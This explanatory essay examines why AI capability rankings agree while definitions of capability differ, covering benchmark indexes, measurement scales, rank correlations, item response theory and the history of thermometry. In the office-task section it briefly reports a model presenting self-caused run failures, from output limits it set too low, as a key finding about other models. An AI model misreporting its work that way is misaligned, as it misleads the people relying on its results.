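# Agreement on rankings without agreement on definitions in judging AI capability

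## Ordering, measuring and defining: the terms of the question

The capability of an AI model is what the model can do. Developers, testing firms, regulators and customers compare models on it, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answers. No single benchmark covers everything people want from a model, so some organisations combine many of them into a capability index, which gives each model one number, and publish the models in order of that number. Others have people vote on which of two answers is better, or give a model ordinary office tasks and mark the results by hand. These methods reflect different ideas of what "capable" means, and specialists argue a good deal about the word but much less about which of two models is ahead.

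The research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into what Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call a single "general capability" scale. Fable 5.2 scored 174. The previous record was 169, so Opus 5.5 stands at 169 or lower.

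The testing firm Artificial Analysis gets the same order using a different idea of capability. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes its Intelligence Index as a composite over "tasks reflecting real-world usage today", with knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each given a quarter of the weight. Fable 5.2 scores 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*) and Opus 5.5 scores 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The firm also runs a test in which human graders rate interactive 3D scenes built by the models. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reported scores of 1,271 for Fable 5.2 and 1,202 for Opus 5.5 in Elo points, a unit taken from chess ratings. The margin of error on Fable's score ran from 1,246 to 1,297, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

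One evaluator looks for whatever general ability shows up across many benchmarks, another looks for performance on a chosen mix of present-day work, and the graders of the 3D test look for scenes that people rate highly. The puzzle is that people who each accepted a different one of these as the only meaning of "capable" would still rank the two models the same way.

Tests don't agree on the order of every pair of models. Fable 5.2 leads OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis has Astra ahead by 1,318 to 1,271 on the 3D test and by 79 to 75 in a trial robotics benchmark. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also put Astra first, on their own benchmark. Agreement is still common enough to need explaining, but these exceptions show that the tests can't all be measuring one thing perfectly.

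### Order, distance and level

Much of the confusion about capability comes from mixing up three kinds of claim. "Fable 5.2 is more capable than Opus 5.5" is a claim of order. "Fable 5.2 is *much* more capable than Opus 5.5" is a claim of distance. So is the claim that Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is twice Opus 5.5's lead over some third model. "Fable 5.2 is capable enough to do an analyst's job" is a claim of level, which doesn't compare Fable 5.2 with any other model.

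The usual terms for the difference come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who set out four levels of measurement in a 1946 article in *Science*, as Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales* recounts. A nominal scale only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale puts things in order without showing how far apart they are. The standard example is mineral hardness, where a harder mineral scratches a softer one but the scratch doesn't show how much harder it is. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. A ratio scale, such as kelvin, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces Stevens's later table of examples, which lists raw test scores under "ordinal", along with mineral hardness and street numbers. The table lists standard scores,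 which are test scores rescaled to a common average and spread, under "interval" with a question mark.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that the scheme's users have never dealt with the objections that statisticians raised when it was new. One difficulty for benchmarks is that a score's scale type depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A count of correct answers is on a ratio scale, because sixty correct answers are twice as many as thirty. As a measure of mathematical ability, the same score is ordinal at best. A pupil who scores 60% is not necessarily twice as good at mathematics as one who scores 30%.

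Suppose three models answer 50%, 90% and 99% of a benchmark's questions correctly. In percentage points, the steps between them are 40 and 9, so progress seems to be slowing down. As odds, meaning correct answers per wrong answer, the same results are 1, 9 and 99. The steps are then 8 and 90, and progress seems to be speeding up. On the natural logarithm of the odds, which many statistical models of test scores use, the steps are about 2.2 and 2.4, and progress looks steady. The models' order is the same on all three scales, but the relative sizes of the steps depend on the scale, and the benchmark results give no basis for choosing one.

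More formally, suppose for the moment that a model has a single amount of ability *c*, and that its score is *s* = *f*(*c*), where *f* is some unknown function that always rises with *c*. Then:

- a higher score means more ability, whatever the exact shape of *f*, so claims of order are safe;
- equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in ability only if *f* is a straight line, *s* = *ac* + *b*, so claims of distance need that extra knowledge;
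- a claim that the model has reached some required ability *t* needs the value of *f* at one particular point, the score *f*(*t*) that corresponds to *t*.

The assumption of a single *c* is a large one, and later sections give reasons to doubt it. But it shows that a claim of level is not simply a stronger version of a claim of distance. One can know where the pass mark lies without knowing how to compare gaps. For example, an ordinal scale of hardness is enough to express whether a mineral scratches window glass, provided glass is on the scale. One can also know how to compare gaps without knowing where the pass mark lies.

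A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high is a case of the reverse, and it helps with two further terms. *Reliability* is how far repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result; this scale is as reliable as anyone could wish. *Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after, a construct being an attribute, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly and that testers infer from results. Weighing yourself ten times will never reveal the 5 kg, and neither will buying a second scale from the same faulty batch. Consistency alone doesn't show that the number means what the label claims. Still, the faulty scale puts a family in the right order of weight and gets every difference between them right. It goes wrong only on level: a person of 78 kg reads as 83 and stays off a ladder rated for 80. (Even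 with the fault corrected, someone who read the number as a measure of fitness would have a validity problem of a deeper sort.)

Evaluators of AI models meet all three kinds of claim, and in practice they can agree on one kind while disagreeing on another. On distance, Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's jump on the ECI notable. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that for most purposes users will not find Fable 5.2 appreciably better than Opus 5.5, and that the difference lies in difficult, complex or long tasks. These views are compatible because there is no gap on tasks where both models already succeed. The choice of tasks therefore affects the size of Fable 5.2's lead but not its direction.

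To judge level, Epoch AI has tried something more demanding than its index. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. When newer models arrived, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six tested met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the ECI. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, also judges level. He asks whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answers "almost".

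The level that matters most to safety policy is the dangerous-capability threshold, a stated degree of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Later sections cover what a ranking can contribute to a claim that a model has reached such a threshold.

### Putting a number on agreement between rankings

"The rankings mostly agree" is vague, but statisticians commonly use two rank correlations to measure agreement exactly. Both range from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones, and both ignore the distances between scores.

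Suppose one test ranks five models A B C D E, and another ranks them A C B D E. *Kendall's tau* works by pairs. Five models form ten pairs, and the two tests agree on nine of them, all except B and C. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

*Spearman's rho* works by places. For each model, take the difference *d* between its two ranks and square it. A, D and E have not moved. B and C have each moved by one place, so the squares add up to 2. With *n* models,

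ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

The two coefficients differ even when they describe the same rankings, so a figure of "0.9" means little without knowing which coefficient it is. Tau is simpler to interpret because, if there are no ties, the chance that both tests rank a randomly chosen pair the same way is (1 + τ)/2, which here is 90%.

Neither coefficient shows *where* in the ranking the disagreement falls. If the second test had swapped D and E at the bottom instead, tau and rho would still be 0.8 and 0.9, although a buyer choosing between B and C would care about only one of the swaps. A single swap also changes the coefficients more when the list is short. Among Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, both indexes rank Fable 5.2 first. Below it, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5, while Artificial Analysis scores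 Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. This is one swap of neighbours, as in the five-model example, but with three models it lowers tau to 0.33 and rho to 0.5. Epoch can barely separate the two swapped models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) ranked them joint first in *The Epoch Brief*.

### The precedent of temperature

People ranked objects by how hot they were long before anyone had a theory of heat. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang explains how that ranking became a measurement.

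The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, showed that one body was hotter than another but had no numbered scale. Makers later added numbers, but in 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that workmen marked their thermometers by private standards "without any agreement or reference to one another", as quoted in NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*. The solution was the fixed point, a phenomenon that always takes place at the same temperature, so that every maker can mark it on every instrument. Such points were hard to find, since water can be heated past its usual boiling point without boiling. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) attributes their eventual stability to "disciplined handling of a materially messy world".

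Fixed points determine two readings on a thermometer but not the readings between them. In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc published a comparison of thermometers containing different liquids, all set to 0 in melting ice and 80 in boiling water. At the temperature De Luc calculated to be exactly halfway, 40.0, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, spirit (alcohol) 33.7 and water 19.2, according to NYU's notes. These thermometers rose together over nearly the whole range, but at the midpoint mercury and water differed by more than 19 degrees.

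De Luc favoured mercury because it was the liquid that came closest to the calculated value. But the calculation assumed that each degree of warming requires the same amount of heat, and checking this requires a thermometer one already trusts. Agreement between methods that had little in common first eased this circularity. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which converts heat into an electric current, and got −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Pouillet had already matched the thermocouple to a thermometer that worked by the expansion of air. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, called the result a "consistent ring" of methods. This kind of agreement covers the distances between temperatures as well as their order, and Pouillet had it before thermodynamics existed. Thermodynamics later gave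 a reason to prefer some instruments to others. As Mapping Ignorance explains, the behaviour of an ideal gas is linearly related to absolute temperature, so gas thermometers come closest to measuring it.

The history of thermometry makes the AI case less strange. It is normal for a young science to have an agreed order without an agreed definition, and the order can still be sound. But agreement on order doesn't guarantee agreement on the size of the differences. Thermometers filled with two different liquids can give nearly the same ranking of bodies by temperature, yet their readings can differ by a quarter of the scale at its midpoint. Two capability indexes can likewise give the same ranking of models but differ just as badly on how fast AI is improving.

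The analogy between temperature and capability is imperfect. Temperature has a test of order that doesn't depend on any thermometer, because heat flows from the hotter of two bodies to the colder when they touch. Mercury and alcohol thermometers also agree, with few exceptions, on which body is hotter. Capability has no such independent test, and its order can change with the subject matter. When GPT-6 Astra was new, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* placed it above Fable 5.1 on the ECI as a whole, by 166 to 164, but below it on the software engineering benchmarks, by 164 to 167.

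Evaluators also lack a reference point as steady as the melting point of ice. By November, GPT-6 Astra's score on the ECI had risen from 166 to 169, presumably because Epoch had added results and recalculated the scale. In the fifth version of its index, Artificial Analysis dropped three evaluations, added two and replaced three more with revised versions. There are good reasons to retire a test that the best models have nearly mastered, but frequent changes to a scale make it harder to tell from the scores whether models are improving.

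The largest gap between measuring capability and measuring temperature is that capability has no theory to explain which measures should be left out. Water makes a bad thermometer, partly because it shrinks as it warms from 0 °C to about 4 °C, so near freezing it gets even the order of temperatures wrong. Physics can now explain why this happens, so the decision not to use water is more than a matter of taste. Benchmark designers have to rely on judgement. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate but included chip design and quantitative trading, arguing that advanced AI will matter most in fields like the latter two. Artificial Analysis gave its four categories equal weight. Both choices are defensible, but both depend on a view of which abilities are worth having, and the dispute over the meaning of "capable" began with that same question.

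## What people mean by AI capability, and cases that separate the meanings

Most benchmark designers define the ability they want to test, but other specialists dispute many of the definitions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, such as reasoning, and the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions contested. The benchmarks without a definition still produce rankings, because a ranking needs only a rule for scoring answers.

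At least eight meanings of "capable" are in use. Most are different ways of summarising the values of *p*(*M*, *t*, *e*), the chance that model *M* succeeds at task *t* in set-up *e*. The set-up includes the prompt, the tools and the time allowed for thinking.

### Average scores and best efforts

Most published benchmark scores are averages. The evaluator picks a population of tasks, fixes one set-up and averages *p* over a sample of the tasks. In this sense, a capable model is one that will probably succeed at a random task from the population. The evidence for this is a large and fair sample, which makes it the easiest meaning to work with. The difficulty is choosing the population. GPT-6 Astra trailed Fable 5.1 on the ECI's software engineering benchmarks but set a record of 170 on the mathematics ones, according to Lee. The amount of mathematics in the average may therefore determine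 which of the two ranks first.

People who test for dangerous capabilities usually care about the highest *p* that anyone can reach by varying the set-up. They call the search for a good set-up *elicitation*. An attacker with enough time will also search for good prompts and tools, so a low score from a careless test is poor evidence of safety. An office manager buying the same model for employees would do better to look at typical performance, the average of *p* over ordinary users' set-ups.

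Industrial psychologists have distinguished between typical and maximum performance for decades, and the two can rank people differently. In *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (1988), Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' speed in a short test with their speed on ordinary shifts. The correlation was weak, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest at work.

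A recent example from AI is GPT-6 Astra, which has two reported scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. According to MindStudio, the model scored 62.7% with the standard test software. OpenAI used its own software, which preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next in a way the standard software doesn't.

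Both scores can be right, because one estimates the model's maximum and the other measures its performance under common conditions. But comparing the 99.9% with rivals' scores from the standard software would be a mistake. A fair comparison of maximum scores would give every model the software that suits it best, and the rivals might gain as much as GPT-6 Astra did. The 37-point difference is therefore evidence about how well GPT-6 Astra can perform, but it doesn't settle how the models rank.

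### A trait behind the scores

Many psychologists and a growing number of AI evaluators, including Epoch with its ECI, think of capability as a hidden trait that makes success more likely, much as strength makes a person more likely to lift a given weight. If such a trait exists, a few numbers per model should be enough to predict the model's results on questions it hasn't attempted. Accurate predictions of this kind are the main evidence for this view.

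Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every reported score rests on some theory of capability, and that evaluators should say which one they hold. Jo and Wilson describe five such theories, all of which come from the testing of humans.

*Classical test theory* is the theory behind plain averages. An observed score φ is a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages out to zero and is unrelated to θ, so with enough testing the average settles on the true score.

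*Item response theory* takes account of differences between questions. With a single ability θ, the chance of a correct answer to question *i* is

P(correct) = σ(*a*ᵢθ − *b*ᵢ)

where *b*ᵢ is the question's difficulty, *a*ᵢ is how strongly success depends on the ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two models with equally many correct answers can receive different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on questions with different values of *a*ᵢ.

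*Cognitive diagnostic models* replace the single ability with a checklist of skills. In Jo and Wilson's example, the question "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction. An AI model with both skills answers correctly unless it slips, and one that lacks either skill can still guess. Suppose slips happen 10% of the time and lucky guesses 20%. A test has ten questions on addition alone and ten that need both skills. Model X gets 9 of the addition questions right and 2 of the mixed ones. The diagnostic reading, that X can add but can't subtract, is more informative than its average of 55%. Model Y gets 6 and 5 right, which is also 55%. No combination of the two skills predicts Y's pattern well, which is a reason to doubt the checklist.

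*Bayesian network skill models* also use a list of skills but let some depend on others. *Response time models* count speed as well as correctness. Jo and Wilson doubt that response time means much for most AI systems, because much of it comes from hardware and network delays. They suggest that the amount of computing a model allocates to a question could replace it.

All five theories treat mistakes as random once ability is taken into account. That is roughly reasonable for people. AI models, however, make mistakes that depend systematically on the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding conversation. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for each of these. For wording alone, the classical equation becomes

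φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + εᵢ

where *s*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reaction to the particular wording *x*ᵢ. A benchmark with one wording per question cannot separate θᵢ from *s*(*x*ᵢ), because only their sum affects the score. Trying several wordings helps, provided that the effects of wording cancel out across the ways in which people would naturally put the question. That is one more assumption.

Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters by running seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, each in many wordings, and analysing the answers under four of the theories. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order but differed on how far apart they were. Item response theory separated models that could not be told apart by their average scores. One Qwen model was equally accurate at a word-category task and at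 spotting sarcasm, but it got a higher ability estimate on the word-category task because those questions were harder.

The two skill-based theories gave different estimates of the AI models' social reasoning from the same answers. The AI models were bad at recommending films, and the diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering its estimate of their social reasoning. The network model included an extra skill, world knowledge, which could explain much of the poor performance, so its estimate of their social reasoning was markedly higher.

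The experiment is mildly reassuring about claims that rank models. But seven models are a small sample, and part of the agreement between the first two theories follows from arithmetic. In the simplest item response model, every *a*ᵢ is the same, so if all the models answer the same questions, the ability estimate always rises with the number of correct answers and the two rankings can't differ.

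Jo and Wilson also reply to people who think benchmarks don't need a theory. Some engineers are content if higher scores go with better products, and others care only whether scores predict what happens after release, such as failures and safety incidents. Jo and Wilson accept both uses but object when people reuse the scores to make claims about progress in general. They seem right about claims about how far apart systems are or how capable each one is. But the engineers have a better case on rankings than Jo and Wilson allow, because the two most common theories gave much the same ranking in Jo and Wilson's own experiment.

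### Breadth, learning and generality

Some researchers judge AI capability by comparison with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition and weights them equally. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Mollick judged Fable 5.2 by a narrower meaning of "AGI", expert-level work on a computer, which leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people.

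The evidence for breadth is a set of scores on different abilities, and how models rank can depend on how those scores are combined. Imagine one model that scores 60 on all ten abilities and another that scores 80 on eight of them and 0 on two. The second model has the higher average, 64 to 60. But the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 60 for the first model and 0 for the second. Someone who thinks that a missing ability severely weakens all the others has reason to prefer the geometric mean, and would rank the first model higher.

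François Chollet, who created the ARC series of benchmarks, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given a system's built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. The definition includes experience because developers can raise a model's skill by giving it more practice. A model that solves 80% of a new kind of puzzle after 10,000 examples is more skilled than one that solves 60% after ten, but the second is probably the more efficient learner. Evidence of capability in this sense has to include the amount of practice, which developers rarely publish. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence of efficient learning only if the model hadn't trained on games much like the ones in the test.

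Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather give up the word "intelligence". They found that models with higher scores on two earlier ARC benchmarks didn't necessarily rank higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They propose measuring generality instead, which they first define as a model's expected performance over a whole environment of tasks. Formally, this is again the average score, taken over a wider population of tasks.

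Their case against a hidden trait rests partly on a thought experiment in which engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who believes in a general "athletic intelligence" fails, supposedly because no finite list of numbers can capture the conflicting demands of the three sports. But three numbers are enough, one for the robot's score in each sport. Believers in a hidden trait make a substantial claim only when they say that *fewer* numbers than tasks are enough, and data can settle that better than a thought experiment.

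Dhar and colleagues are on firmer ground when they go on to criticise averages. Two models can have the same average although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore look at ψ(*h*), the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, and calculate how widely its successes are spread:

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*  and  Γ = 1/*S*

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty at which the model succeeds, and Γ is its generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula to separate generality from ability. It is meant to favour a model that succeeds reliably up to some difficulty and then stops, but used alone it can rank models absurdly. Suppose a weak model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, and a strong model does the same up to difficulty 4. The strong model can do everything the weak one can, and more. But for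 a model with a sharp cut-off at *H*, *S*² is *H*³/12, so the strong model has eight times the spread and only an eighth of the generality. A ranking by capability would also need a measure of ability.

### Useful work, and a near tie that becomes a gap

For an employer, a capable model is one whose output is worth paying for. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The evidence is finished work, judged by the standards of the trade. An evaluator who adopts this meaning still has to decide which work counts. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject weighting industries by their share of the economy, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. The best model at launch scored 12% on their benchmark, also called GDPx.

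Epoch drew the tasks for its test from its own office's work. The October round used 11 tasks, each with a rubric, or list of requirements. The score is the share of rubric items that the model's output meets. Hong and colleagues point out that a task scored at 65% is still failed, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back any such work from a person. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

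In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly level on the ECI. So the same organisation got a near tie between the two models on one meaning of "capable" and a wide gap on another.

The ECI gave no clear order between the two models and the office tasks gave one, so the order did not reverse. A single underlying ability could explain both results if the quality of office work rises steeply with ability in this range, because a difference too small to notice on the ECI could then become 17 points on a rubric. Chance could also have contributed. If the gap between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points, and a gap of 17 would be a little under two standard errors.

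GDPx weakens the single-ability explanation. Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first on it, despite calling the model bad at software engineering. A steep curve can widen the gap between two models but can't reverse their order. Unless one of the two results is a fluke, being good at Epoch's kind of work and being good at GDPx's mix of chip design, trading, law and other fields are different abilities, and both count as economically useful. People could therefore agree that "capable" means "able to do valuable work" and still disagree about which model is ahead.

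Neither model met Epoch's standard for employees, so the two were rated the same on level. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. However, Epoch's scores may slightly understate the models' level. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. That makes sense in a test of what remains to be automated, but it means models get no credit for work they have already mastered.

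### Consistency, and models that tie at their best

A company that wants to run a model unattended needs it to succeed every time. If a model succeeds at each step of a job with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting through *k* steps without a mistake is *p*ᵏ. At 97% per step, a job of 23 steps fails slightly more often than it succeeds. To such a company, a capable model gets the same kind of task right consistently, and showing this takes repeated trials.

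*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark built at Google, with 544 elementary prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. The strictest measure gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four variants correctly on all four tries, sixteen correct answers in total. On that measure the five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

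If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The five models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families. This fits Jo and Wilson's view that AI errors are systematic.

The stricter measure lowers scores and also separates models that tie at 100% on the lenient one, producing a clear leader. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a sample of twelve models from three developers, Kelly and colleagues found scores between 98.5% and 100% on the lenient measure and between 18.6% and 92.4% on the strict one.

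A demand for consistency can reverse a ranking, depending on how the mistakes are distributed across questions. If each model's chance of success were the same on every question, the model with the higher *p* would also have the higher *p*ᵏ. But suppose one model always gets the same 97 questions out of 100 right and always misses the other three, while a second model has a 98% chance on every question. The second model is ahead on a single try, but when each question has to be right four times in a row, it drops to 92% while the first stays at 97%. The top five models in Kelly and colleagues' test were within two points of one another on a single try, so even a slight concentration of mistakes on particular questions could reorder them.

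The strict scores depend on visual perception as well as consistency. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, and Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. A perfectly consistent model with poor visual perception would therefore score badly. The scores also don't measure the error rate in everyday use, because each family grew out of a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. The benchmark is thus made up of easy questions that are unusually hard for AI models. Even so, the best model failed the strict test on about one family in thirteen, and people can solve nearly all of these tasks without any special knowledge.

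## How closely benchmark rankings agree

Two benchmarks that test different things usually rank the same models in roughly the same order. Epoch AI measured this agreement using results up to 2025 from 17 benchmarks (15, according to its description of the method). It calculated the Spearman rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common, and the median was 0.73. The median was only somewhat higher for pairs from the same category, such as maths or coding, than for pairs from different categories (0.79 versus 0.68).

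If scores are normally distributed, a rho of 0.73 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.54, which means that two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better about 77% of the time. The same conversion gives 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different categories, compared with 50% by chance. A coding benchmark therefore predicts the order of models on a maths benchmark nearly as well as a second maths benchmark would. But the coding and maths benchmarks would still disagree on about one pair of models in four, which is a lot for someone choosing between two particular models.

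### How much one dimension captures

Principal component analysis can show whether a single ranking underlies all these correlations. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component accounts for about half the variance in benchmark scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so models that score high on it tend to be good at everything. The second component barely stands out from what random data would produce. Models that score high on it do well at agentic tasks, which take many steps and involve using tools, and badly at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's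 Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

Newer figures for the first component are higher. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, as of May 2026. More than three quarters of the model-benchmark pairs had no score, so they analysed subsets of models and benchmarks with complete scores. In these subsets, the first component accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance, and the first two together for more than 90%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. The usual figure for batteries of human mental tests is 40% to 60%.

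It would be a mistake to conclude that benchmarks have come to agree more since Epoch's analysis, because the first component's share depends on how many benchmarks go in. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With *r* = 0.5, this share is 63% for four benchmarks and 51% for forty. The blocks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed had between 4 and 13 benchmarks, while Epoch started from the 39 in its index and left out the older ones. The number of benchmarks isn't the whole explanation, though, because a share of 90% in a block of four still requires an average correlation of about 0.87.

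### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

If one dimension captures so much, it makes sense to estimate each model's place on it directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that Epoch uses for the ECI. The method assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of the model.
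- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals it scores 50%.
- α_b is the slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that point.
- σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory.

Ho and colleagues apply the curve to whole benchmarks and not to single questions, because results for single questions are often unavailable.

Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete table would have held. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

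Overlaps between benchmarks make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one each have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, a middling model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, and a new model scores 50% on the hard one. On the S-shaped curve, 88% is two units above the 50% point and 12% is two units below it. The middling model is therefore two units above the old one, and the new model is two units above the middling one, so the new model is four units above the old one even though they share no benchmark. Real data contain many such links, which aren't perfectly consistent, and the fit is a compromise between them.

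The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences C_m − D_b unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and all the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix the scale by choice, and gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fable 5.2's score of 174 therefore means only that its lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and even that depends on the curve having the right shape. Because Epoch fits all the data jointly, a new result for one model can slightly shift the scores of others.

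As long as the slopes are positive, the formula predicts that a more capable model will score higher on *every* benchmark, and it treats any reversal as error. So the ECI's ranking can't count as evidence that benchmarks agree, and neither can its correlations with the benchmarks it is made from (Epoch AI reports a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96). Better evidence comes from how well the formula reproduces the scores and how well the index predicts something else.

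Ho and colleagues checked both, using R-squared, the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. For the scores, R-squared averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

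The outside check used *time horizons*, which are estimates by the research organisation METR of how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest, getting an R-squared of 0.85. The same test with single benchmarks gave a median of 0.62 across the 18 with enough data. A few single benchmarks did better than the index, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath at 0.97, but on so few models that the figures mean little. Combining benchmarks does seem to help, but part of the 0.85 must come from both quantities rising over the several years that METR's models span.

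### Predicting results from other results

If benchmarks share a ranking, it should be possible to hide some results and recover the order from the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of their table. They then checked whether the predictions put the higher-scoring model first in pairs of models on the same benchmark, where at least one of the two scores was hidden. The predictions did so for 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart, 88.0% of pairs at least two points apart, and 83.8% of pairs with no minimum gap.

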